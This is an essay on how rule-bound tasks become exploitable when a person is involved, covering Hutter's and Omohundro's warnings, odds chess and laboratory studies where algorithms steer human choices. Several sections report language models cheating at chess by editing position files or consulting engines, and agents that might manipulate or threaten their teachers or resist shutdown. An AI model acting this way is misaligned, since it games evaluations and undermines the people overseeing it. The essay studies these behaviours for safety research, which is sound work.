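# How tasks with fixed rules become open when a person is part of them

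## What makes a task closed, and how a person in it opens it

A task is closed when its stated rules completely fix the legal moves, the possible outcomes and the scoring. Board games are the standard example. Designers of benchmarks, examinations and security tests often want their tasks to be closed too, so that they can compare contestants without arguing over who won. Most of these tasks also involve a person, who plays against the contestant, helps it, marks its answers or rewards it for good ones. People respond to flattery, money, tiredness and threats, and the rules rarely cover all of these. A task with complete written rules can therefore still be won in ways the rules don't mention. This matters for AI safety because an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, may find these ways without anyone intending it to.

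### The game on paper and the game in a room

In *Game Playing*, Epstein defines a game as a finite set of playing pieces and a finite, unchanging set of rules. The rules specify where pieces may be placed, how a player may change one position into another, where play starts and ends, and the numerical value of each ending. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, a position consists of nine squares, each empty or marked, and whose turn it is. A legal move puts the player's own mark in an empty square. Play ends at three in a row or a full board, with a win, a loss or a draw.

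The game has only 4,520 positions, not counting finished games. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a neural network that uses a table of just 80 entries and never loses, whether it moves first or second. An exhaustive search confirmed this against every possible line of play, which makes it a stronger result than a good record against good opponents.

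Whether a task is closed has little to do with its size. According to Epstein, chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a search space of around 10¹²⁰, far too large to search exhaustively, but its rules are as complete as those of noughts and crosses.

Such rules describe what Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls a logical game, which is a game imagined as if its rules were the only physics and the players could do nothing else. In logical chess, the universe contains only a board and two disembodied players. Real chess happens in a room, where, Yudkowsky points out, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, shoot them, or rearrange the board while they look elsewhere. His list could also include picking the move that this opponent is most likely to misread, annoying them until they lose concentration, offering to throw the next few games, paying off the referee, or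 tampering with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Almost all of these methods work through a person, and even secretly rearranging the board depends on the opponent not looking.

Yudkowsky classes real-world chess as a rich domain and logical chess as a narrow one. A domain is rich when it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known workings put no firm bound on what someone could achieve in it. Logical chess has too many strategies to search, but firm bounds are easy to find. A lone king cannot give checkmate, for example, so a player left with only a king can at best draw against an opponent who plays on. In real-world chess, the same player can still win by paying the opponent to resign, because a resignation counts whatever its reason. By this standard, even noughts and crosses becomes rich when two people play it in the real world, and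 Yudkowsky uses the imagined version of the game as his example of an indisputably narrow domain.

A player can leave the logical game without knowing it. In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at UT Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row version of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution, describes one entry, an evolved neural network. Its output format happened to allow moves enormously far from the other pieces, and making such a move right away won many games, so the behavior evolved. The opposing programs expanded their internal copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal on an infinite board, but it won because the opponents had finite memory, which is not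 part of the game's rules.

That match involved only programs. A human channel is the same kind of leak, except that the agent's actions change the outcome through a person, by a route the rules don't score. Exploitative play, which means choosing legal moves because this particular opponent is likely to mishandle them, is a borderline case. The rules score the move, but the agent chooses it because of a fact about the opponent.

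### Two early warnings and an objection

Marcus Hutter's work on AIXI contains an early statement of the worry. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which Hutter developed in a series of papers and a 2005 book. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. It picks the action that maximises the expected value of

r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m

where k is the present cycle and m the last one. The expectation runs over every computable environment that fits the agent's experience so far, with more weight on simpler environments. For chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Nothing in the sum records how a reward came about, and the opponent is simply part of the environment. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a long article on the model, that against a perfect player the agent converges on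 perfect play, while against players of limited rationality it can take advantage of the limits.

The same article extends the point to whoever gives the reward. Hutter writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their reward by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He regards this as a general social problem that successful AI will bring, not one specific to AIXI. If no one can be manipulated, the agent might interfere with its reward signal directly, though he expects it not to, because doing so would be unlikely to help it survive. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) still lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among social questions that are mostly unexplored.

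In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro used a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a capable robot with chess as its goal will resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), attributes the trouble to what the goal leaves out. The robot's utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes for it) rewards winning as many games as possible against good players but gives no negative weight to murder. The paper also lists manipulation, between trade and theft, as a way to obtain what others own.

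Omohundro's warning in the 2008 lecture about how to define the chess robot's goal matters more for closed tasks than the robot's crimes do. If the goal is to "make the internal win counter as large as possible", the robot could skip the chess and raise the counter. His remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. This deals with the counter, but it doesn't stop the robot from paying its opponent to lose, because the robot would still have won a real game in the world.

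*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, disputes the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program searches a space that its programmers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would not produce a plan to drug the opponent, because the space contains no such plan. The post concedes that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

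This objection seems right for an ordinary chess engine, and it improves the argument by shifting it from what the agent wants to what the agent can do. An agent that can send messages or spend money belongs with the drone. But a limited set of actions keeps an agent inside the game only if the effects of those actions stay there too. The tic-tac-toe player of 1997 could also only make moves on a board. It had no concept of an opponent's memory and no plan to exhaust it, yet selection for wins was enough to produce a move that had an effect outside the game.

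### The roles a person can hold

People can have different roles in a task, as Hutter's teacher and Omohundro's victims do, and all of these roles can occur in chess. The opponent is the obvious one, since the result depends on their attention, judgement and willingness to play on. A helper gives the agent something it lacks, like the chess tutors Omohundro's robot would want money to hire. A judge, such as a referee, decides whether a result stands.

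A person whose own reaction is the reward resembles a judge, but can't make a judge's mistake of misapplying a standard, because the task has no standard separate from that reaction. Hutter's teacher is in this position, and so is anyone whose feedback trains an AI system, which is why influencing such people has its own name, feedback tampering.

The last role is the bystander, who has no part in the task, like the owner of a computer that the chess robot breaks into. An agent can harm bystanders as a side effect that doesn't change the score. They become part of a human channel only when something they do or own affects the result. Roles can also overlap. A tournament official who repairs a machine between rounds and rules on its games is both helper and judge, and the machine's dealings with the official during repairs may influence the rulings.

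### Three conditions for an exploitable channel

A person's presence in any of these roles does not by itself give the agent anything to gain. For that, three things have to hold together:

1. The outcome depends on a person's state or choice.
2. The agent can affect that person by a path that the rules do not score.
3. The objective counts the result whatever path led to it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal counterpart in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with a node D for the agent's decision and a node U for its utility. They then ask whether the agent would use its decision to control a given variable X between D and U. The answer depends on whether X is useful to control and whether the agent can control it.

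Their definition compares the utility that an optimal agent expects with the utility it would expect if X alone reacted as though the agent had made some particular decision d. If the two differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control X, which they call an instrumental control incentive. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

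In their running example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts shift the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine the clicks, which are the system's utility. The shifted opinions lie on the chain from the system's decision to its utility, so the system may have an incentive to influence them. For instance, it might show posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions the user started with also affect the clicks, and the system would benefit from setting them, but it has no incentive to do so because no arrow runs to them from its decision.

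If X is the person, the conditions follow fairly directly. The arrow from X to U is missing if the result does not depend on the person, and the arrow from D to X is missing if the agent cannot influence the person. The condition on the objective is the one designers can alter while leaving the agent's access to the person the same. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, using a separate model of what the original user would have clicked on. The posts may still change the user, but that change no longer increases the reward. The scheme depends on the model continuing to predict the original user's clicks. If it learns from the user's changed opinions, the old incentive returns.

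*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) also illustrates what an objective can omit, using a chess machine that smashes a rival machine that might beat it. Most people told to "maximise profits" would balance that instruction against norms like not killing and not stealing without being reminded of them, but a machine has only the instruction. Hibbard also notes that the self-driving cars of the time had no way to manipulate or threaten people, because engineers had mostly designed the cars' model of roads, signs and pedestrians, and it could not express such actions. He expects that protection to disappear in systems that learn their own models of society from billions of users.

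The chain of arrows is necessary but not sufficient. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, but an agent may have such a path and no reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their diagrams capture structure, so they show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is compared with another, which would require numbers.

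### What the channel is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and there are no draws. An agent that plays honestly wins 30% of its games. If it also influences the opponent, it wins half of the games it would have lost. Its average score rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65, a gain of 0.35.

To deter an attempt, the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, must exceed 0.35. If officials catch one attempt in ten, the penalty must be greater than 3.5 wins. If the agent is strong enough to win 95% of its games honestly, only 5% are left to convert, so the gain falls to 0.025. At the same detection rate, any penalty above a quarter of a win is then enough. In general, the gain is c(1 − p), where p is the honest win rate and c is the share of losses that the channel converts.

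In many tasks, the only penalty for cheating is disqualification, so an agent that officials catch loses the game. By cheating, the agent therefore also risks losing a game it could have won honestly. Cheating improves its chances if the probability of escaping detection, multiplied by the improved win rate, is larger than p, its chance of winning honestly.

| Honest win rate | Win rate using the channel | Expected penalty needed to deter | Detection rate needed if the only penalty is losing the game |
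|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.5% | above 0.025 | above 2.6% |
| 60% | 80% | above 0.20 | above 25% |
| 30% | 65% | above 0.35 | above 54% |
| 0% | 50% | above 0.50 | no rate short of certainty |

The agent in the bottom row has no chance of winning honestly, so it has nothing to lose by being disqualified. Disqualification therefore deters it only if it is certain to be caught.

This calculation assumes that c is constant, but it may vary. An opponent who beats the agent seven times in ten may also be harder to rattle. The agent may not know that the channel exists, or using it may take time that honest play needs. I've also assumed that the agent cares only about winning, and the calculation is different for one that also values honesty. Still, bribing a referee takes no skill at chess, so there is no obvious reason for c to drop to zero when p does.

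If that is right, closed tasks should open more readily the harder they are, and most readily when honest success is impossible. The pressure to open a task should ease as agents get better at it, and return when designers replace it with a harder one.

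## Chess: winning on the board and winning through the opponent

Strong chess players choose some moves to suit the opponent, and nobody objects. Players and their teams have also tried to unsettle opponents away from the board, which the rules forbid but officials struggle to prevent. More recently, AI models playing against a chess program have won by changing the stored position instead of outplaying the program.

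### Legal moves that suit the opponent

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by minimax, which assumes a perfect opponent. The program looks ahead, supposes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off even so:

minimax value of a move = the lowest value among the positions that the opponent's replies can lead to

Exploitative play replaces this worst case with an average over what this particular opponent is likely to do:

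exploitative value of a move = the sum, over all replies, of P(reply) × the value of the resulting position

Suppose one move guarantees a draw, worth half a point, and another sets a trap. The trap wins unless the opponent finds one hidden reply, in which case it loses. A minimax player values the trap at 0 and takes the draw. An exploitative player who expects the opponent to find the reply 30% of the time values the trap at 0.7 and sets it. If the opponent actually finds the reply 80% of the time, the trap is worth only 0.2, and the exploitative player would have done better with the draw.

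In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Larry Kaufman (2024), a grandmaster who worked on the chess engine Komodo, defended choosing moves with the opponent in mind. In the game under discussion, Black could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Any grandmaster would win with the extra rook, but even a grandmaster might miss the mate. Kaufman argued that if two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result, which can depend on the opponent.

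Such choices come up constantly in odds chess, where the stronger side starts with a piece missing. An engine that starts without a knight will almost certainly lose to perfect play whatever it does, so strict minimax gives all its moves the same value. To choose between them, it needs some model of the mistakes people make.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses a neural network, has a "contempt" setting that makes it evaluate positions as though the opponent were weaker. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that this worked very well in odds games, where one side starts with fewer pieces. He thinks playing the best move in these games matters much less than keeping up the tension. To create winning chances, Leela often has to make its position objectively worse, for example by sacrificing pawns when it is already missing a knight. In one month of online games without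 its queenside knight, it scored 505 points from 551 games of blitz (a few minutes per player) and 57 from 61 at the slower rapid speed. Its opponents had an average rating of 2389, and its results at all speeds matched those of a player rated 2818.

The project has since trained networks specifically for odds. Marcogio9 (2024), describing this work for the project, reports that another engine, Komodo Dragon, had earlier won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds. Leela has done far better than Komodo Dragon, even with larger handicaps. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 9.5–4.5 even though Leela started each game without a rook. In a blitz challenge that Leela Chess Zero (2026) organised, the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight and still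 scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players. These comparisons are rough because the hardware, opponents and time limits differed.

The effect of giving people more time is better evidence that the wins depend on human error. After a slow-play event, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compared performance in classical and blitz games. The usual estimate of the gap between the two is around 500 rating points, and playing at odds seems to widen it, as we would expect if Leela wins through mistakes that people avoid when they have longer to think.

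Nakamura's match also raises the possibility that losing itself affects a player. He described himself as "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration. The forum post rejects this explanation because both of his wins came near the end, when frustration should have hurt his play the most.

All of this happens on the board, where the opponent can see and answer every move. The strategy also has a weakness that the opponent can exploit in turn. Leela tends to avoid exchanges, which is risky in sharp openings, where a patient player can work out by trial and error how to get a decisive advantage. A designer who wanted to ban exploitative play would have to ban moves based on why the player chose them.

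### Pressure on the person: Baguio, 1978

The 1978 world championship match in Baguio, in the Philippines, is the standard example of pressure away from the board. Anatoly Karpov, the Soviet champion, played Viktor Korchnoi, who had defected from the Soviet Union two years earlier. The title went to the first player to win six games, and draws didn't count.

During the second game, Karpov's team sent him a blueberry yogurt that he hadn't asked for. Korchnoi's team protested that it could be a coded message, which would have been illegal help. Korchnoi's team later said they had meant the protest as a parody, but the officials took it seriously and regulated what Karpov could receive and when.

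The longer dispute concerned Vladimir Zukhar, a psychologist in Karpov's delegation, who sat near the front of the audience and stared at Korchnoi. Korchnoi's side complained that Zukhar was trying to hypnotize him, and Korchnoi wore mirrored glasses. Before the seventeenth game, Korchnoi used several minutes of his own clock demanding that officials move Zukhar back. He later ran short of time and let Karpov checkmate him. Korchnoi then brought two members of the Ananda Marga religious movement into his camp, and they meditated in the hall. The Soviet side objected because a court had convicted both of attempted murder.

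Karpov won by six games to five. There is no good evidence that Zukhar could hypnotise anyone, but the dispute over him used up minutes on Korchnoi's clock, leaving him less time to think. It is impossible to say how much the pressure mattered overall. Korchnoi recovered from 5–2 down to 5–5, which doesn't suggest that he had lost his nerve. But he lost the match by only one game, so even a small effect could have decided the title.

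### The faulty move of 1997

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3.5 to 2.5. A popular account traces the loss to a software fault in the first game, which Kasparov won. Near the end of that game, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it played a random legal one. That night, Kasparov and his adviser Frederic Friedel concluded that the machine had rejected the natural alternative after calculating that it led to checkmate more than twenty moves later.

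On this account, Kasparov went into the second game believing that his opponent could calculate much further ahead than it could. He resigned that game, but analysts soon reported that he could have forced a draw from the final position by checking the king endlessly.

Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, and the report of the misreading comes from Kasparov's own camp. But nobody can show that the rook move cost Kasparov the match, and the second game is a simpler explanation for his loss. In that game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet positional move that Kasparov thought no computer would find. His complaints at the time, including his suspicion that a person had intervened, were about that game.

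The resignation is easier to interpret. A player decides to resign by judging which moves the opponent will find, so the result depended partly on what Kasparov believed about Deep Blue, even though no agent was trying to influence his beliefs. Deep Blue could not have tried to, because it had no model of his state of mind.

### What the rule against distraction can enforce

FIDE's *Article 11*, the part of the international chess federation's Laws of Chess that covers players' conduct, forbids players "to distract or annoy the opponent in any manner whatsoever." This includes making unreasonable claims or draw offers and bringing a source of noise into the playing area. A player who breaks the rule faces penalties from the arbiter, the official in charge, and can normally appeal. A player who persistently refuses to follow the Laws loses the game.

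In practice the rule covers much less than its wording suggests, because an arbiter can only punish conduct that someone notices and can attribute to a player. Repeated draw offers are easy to establish, but a stare is harder, and a reputation that frightens opponents isn't conduct at all. The rule also applies only to players, and Zukhar was a spectator. Arbiters have to deal with people like him under a separate duty, set out in an older edition of FIDE's Laws, to make sure that nobody disturbs the players.

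In the older edition, the arbiter's penalties start with a warning, then extra time for the opponent or less for the offender, and only then loss of the game. If a first offence usually brings a warning, a player risks little by trying once. The rule on electronic devices is much stricter. A player who evidently has an unapproved device on them in the playing venue loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty. It is easy to prove that a player has a phone, but to punish a distraction, an arbiter has to judge what one person did to another.

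### An AI model with access to the board

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, replaced the human opponent with a chess engine. Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish told language models to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The same shell gave them access to the game's files. Before each move, the models wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad that the researchers could read.

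Time reported the first results in February 2025. Two of the seven models tried to cheat without any hint from the researchers. OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one game that o1-preview was losing, it wrote that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that held the position, and Stockfish resigned. In other attempts, the models took moves from a copy of Stockfish or overwrote the game's scripts.

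None of the remaining models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) tried to cheat unprompted. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time when the researchers described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion. These two models could therefore find a way to cheat and use it, but had lacked a reason to think that ordinary play would fail.

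An August 2025 revision of the study added OpenAI's o3. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that, in the revised study, o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won normally, while o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tests, also cites the 88% figure.

The rates apply to particular versions of the models. Volkov told Time that o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary tests. He said the rate then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards, and the team left the earlier results out. He thought tighter safeguards might also explain why o1 and o3-mini didn't cheat. The figure for R1 is probably too low, because heavy demand at the time limited the model's reasoning time.

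The models had no human opponent to distract, so they had to go through the computer instead, which makes this specification gaming that doesn't rely on influencing a person. They still had the usual incentive to look for another way to win, because they had almost no chance of beating Stockfish fairly and risked no penalty for trying something else.

### Whether "win" allowed it

Many readers objected that the models had done what the researchers asked. López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, cites Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington. Bergstrom considered it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the available moves, which included rewriting the board. López adds that it would have been a real alignment problem if the models had broken the rules after the researchers told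 them to follow the rules.

In later online debate, a more detailed version of the objection attributed the result more to the instructions than to the models. Editing a game file is cheating in a tournament, but not when a programmer does it to check whether an engine resigns correctly. Palisade's instructions did not mention a tournament or a measurement of skill. They invited the models to look around, and the files were not protected from them. A model might reasonably have treated the task as a puzzle about chess.

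Palisade Research still calls the models' conduct cheating. It accepts that the task was somewhat ambiguous, but argues that nearly all chess games follow well-known rules and that the models know this. It also points out that most models given the same instructions did not touch the files. o3 cheated even in versions without the invitation to look around.

Critics can fairly reply that knowing the rules of chess doesn't settle whether a particular task is a game of chess or a puzzle that involves one. The difference between models is harder for them to explain, although some models may have read the instructions more literally than others. The scratchpad note shows that o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly, but a model that believed it had permission could have written the same sentence.

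This dispute matters much less for designing tasks than for predicting what the same models would do under clearer instructions, which experiments can test. If the critics are right, the literal objective permitted a win by editing the board, which is exactly how specification gaming arises.

### Clearer instructions in 2026

In September 2026, Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs published a new version of the chess test. The agent played Stockfish, without being told the opponent's name, on a computer where it could also reach a chess engine. Asking that engine for moves counted as cheating. Unlike in Palisade's test, the agent was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess.

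*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, repeated the test and then changed one sentence. In the original sentence, the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best current chess algorithms. In the new one, it was to measure the agent's chess ability "with other players". Everything else stayed the same, including the opponent. With the new wording, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both cheated much less.

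*Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot by a separate group, echohive, tested a different change by giving ten agents a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that never mentioned chess engines. None of them used the opponent's engine, and all ten lost.

| Test | Model | Instructions | Games in which the agent used the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | beat the best algorithms | 18 of 20 |
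| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | play other players | 3 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | beat the best algorithms | 6 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | play other players | 0 of 20 |
| echohive | GPT-6 Astra | no agreement | 3 of 10 |
| echohive | GPT-6 Astra | honesty agreement | 0 of 10 |

The fall from 18 games to 3 is far too large to be due to chance, but the echohive difference could easily be, as its author acknowledges.

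Phan and colleagues think the original sentence set an obviously impossible task and so left the agent unsure what the user wanted. That partly supports the critics of the Palisade study. But the new sentence both made engine help look less appropriate and made a fair win look more likely. The agent's real chances never changed, since Stockfish was the opponent both times. If the second change mattered, the agent was responding to its own estimate of those chances, which would also fit the effect of Palisade's hint.

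Agents also try to cheat at tasks that are possible. The benchmark's own board games start the agent in a favourable position in chess or Go. The agent is told that it is in a tournament to evaluate its playing ability, and it may restart up to six times. The instructions encourage it to look through the files, where it can find a way to reach an engine, and they don't explicitly forbid engine help. Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in every game and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The positions were hard despite the advantage, and these agents may still have doubted that they could win. But the rates differed this much on the same positions, so the model clearly matters as well as the task.

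Phan and colleagues also tested López's argument by adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then stopped cheating at chess. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games, and ambiguity about whether winning was all that mattered can't excuse that. The newest models may be better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

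Describing the opponent as stronger doesn't always increase cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play copies of themselves at Battleship, a blind auction and a word game. One file leaked the opponent's instructions, and another let a player add text to what the opponent read each turn. The researchers described the opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. Changing the description shifted the cheating rate by less than one standard error for most models, although rates varied widely between models and games. The results may differ from chess because a capable Battleship opponent is still beatable, whereas a language model told to outplay the best chess engines has good reason to expect to lose.

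## Laboratory games in which an algorithm learned to steer its human opponent

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes programs trained on models of how people behave in three simple laboratory tasks. These models were much more detailed than the rough model of human error that a chess engine needs to play at odds. The programs steered new participants towards outcomes that the researchers had picked in advance, and could influence them only through moves that the rules allowed.

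### A model of the person, then an opponent for the model

Training such a program takes far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so the researchers worked in two stages.

They first fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to choices that people had made in ordinary versions of each task. On every trial the network receives the person's last choice, the reward it brought and whatever is now on the screen. It then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to minimise

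L = − Σ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the choice a that the person actually made, and the sum runs over all people and trials. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had argued for such networks because the usual models assume a particular learning process and may fit real behaviour badly.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the network and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens actions that earn more reward. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or received and earned its own reward when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.

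The adversary then played against real people for the first time. In two of the three tasks, the network stayed in use. It updated its internal state after each of the participant's choices, and the adversary used that state to decide its next move.

### Steering a choice between two equal options

Dan and Loewenstein designed the two-option task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) for a competition in influencing people's choices. A participant chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. If the chosen square carries a reward on that trial, the participant sees a smiling face and earns a cent.

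Before each of the participant's choices, the adversary sets which squares will carry a reward. Its goal is to make the participant choose one side, the target, as often as possible, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each side. Once a side has had 25, it gets no more, and if the adversary holds back rewards for too long, the task forces them onto the remaining trials.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to existing data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These participants chose the target 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% expected from an even split and had no control group with randomly placed rewards.

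The equal totals didn't prevent steering because each reward belongs to a single trial. If the participant picks the other side, the reward disappears and they never learn that it was there. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone chooses the target 70 times and the other side 30 times. The adversary puts the target's rewards on trials where this person has a 90% chance of choosing the target. They find about 22.5 of the 25, so 32% of their target choices pay off. It puts the other side's rewards on trials where the person has only a 10% chance of choosing that side. They find about 2.5, and only 8% of those choices pay off. More generally, for each side,

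expected payoff rate = 25% + Cov(reward, chance of choosing that side) / average chance of choosing that side

The covariance across trials is positive when rewards tend to fall on trials where the person is likely to choose that side, and negative when they tend to fall on other trials. The rules fix the 25% but leave the covariance to the adversary.

In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target steadily. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, saving some rewards for later, and used up the other option's rewards while the person wasn't choosing it. If the simulated person strayed, the adversary rewarded the target more often again.

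These tactics depended on an accurate model of the learner. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but the network fitted to people chose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against that network got Q-learning to choose the target 55% of the time.

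An accurate model of the opponent can also be a hand-written rule instead of a neural network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, beat every other entrant in Dan and Loewenstein's competition with such a rule. They guessed that people are drawn to regularity, so their program rewarded the target in an easily noticed pattern that broke off when the participant tried the other side. Under the same limit of 25 rewards a side, 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. Nobody compared the two methods directly, but their similar results suggest that this weakness in human players is not hard to find.

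In the same study, participants won about 25 rewards on average while the algorithm steered them, roughly what they would have won by choosing at random. Those who split their choices most evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference worth about three cents.

### Causing mistakes and gaining trust

In the go/no-go task, participants see 350 pictures, one at a time. They should press the space bar for the common kind, which makes up 90% of the pictures, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary arranged the pictures to cause as many mistakes as possible, keeping the number of each kind fixed. Unlike the other adversaries, it received no information about the participant's responses.

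Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who saw the pictures in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. This second group made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare pictures near the end, when people had been more likely to get them wrong, but still spread them out, since people could have stayed alert for one short cluster. The effect is modest. The researchers also excluded anyone with 32 or more mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about the least attentive participants.

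The repeated trust game has ten rounds. In each, the participant receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner decides how much to give back. The adversary played the partner and could return none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. Returning more left it with less money in that round but could encourage larger investments later.

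The researchers fitted a network to data from 232 people who had played with a partner that repaid at random, then trained two adversaries, one selfish and one fair. The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, was trained to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more than either the random partner or the fair adversary. It made high repayments early on, especially to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and gave back nothing in the last round.

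The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, tried to equalize the two players' total earnings, and it left a smaller gap than the selfish or random partner did. When a participant invested 10 units, it typically returned about 10 of the resulting 30, so both players finished the round with about 20. It also repaid generously at the start to encourage investment, because a participant who invests less than 5 units ends the round ahead whatever the partner does.

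### Limits on quantity and control of timing

All of these adversaries except the fair one exploited their opponents' weaknesses, much as engines do in odds chess. They took advantage of predictable patterns in how people learn and pay attention, which the programs could learn from records of a few hundred other people.

In the two-option and go/no-go tasks, the rules limited how many rewards or pictures of each kind the adversary could use, but it influenced participants through when it used them. To close these tasks, a designer would also have to take away its control of the timing, for instance by drawing the order at random. Denying the adversary access to the participant's responses is a weaker remedy, because the go/no-go adversary worked without them. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations against Q-learning, a schedule fixed in advance produced 64% target choices, compared with 70%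 for one that adapted to the player.

### An audit for hidden steering

Someone outside the task might at least detect the steering. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-option and go/no-go tasks using much smaller networks of four internal units, whose behaviour they could map. They looked for fixed points, the levels of preference at which a network settles if the same event keeps repeating.

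In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. On a log-odds scale, this is a shift from a 56–44 lean in one direction to a 75–25 lean in the other. The fixed point for the rare pictures in the go/no-go task also changed sign. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes how people respond overall rather than manipulating them trial by trial. The timing of individual rewards could still cause that change, since a person who has learned that rewards come irregularly has reason to persist through a run of failures.

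They also report that the 36% of participants who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at baseline. Across participants, the baseline fixed point correlated with susceptibility at −0.60. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, some of this correlation would appear anyway, because people who start low have more room to rise.

The proposed audit fits one of these small networks to each user's activity log, finds the network's fixed point and flags users who have drifted outside the normal range. An auditor could do this without access to the program that sets the rewards. But the audit needs a comparison group that nobody is steering, which may be hard to find among the users of a large online service. It could also raise false alarms, because users may change their habits when a service improves.

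### Language models as the participants

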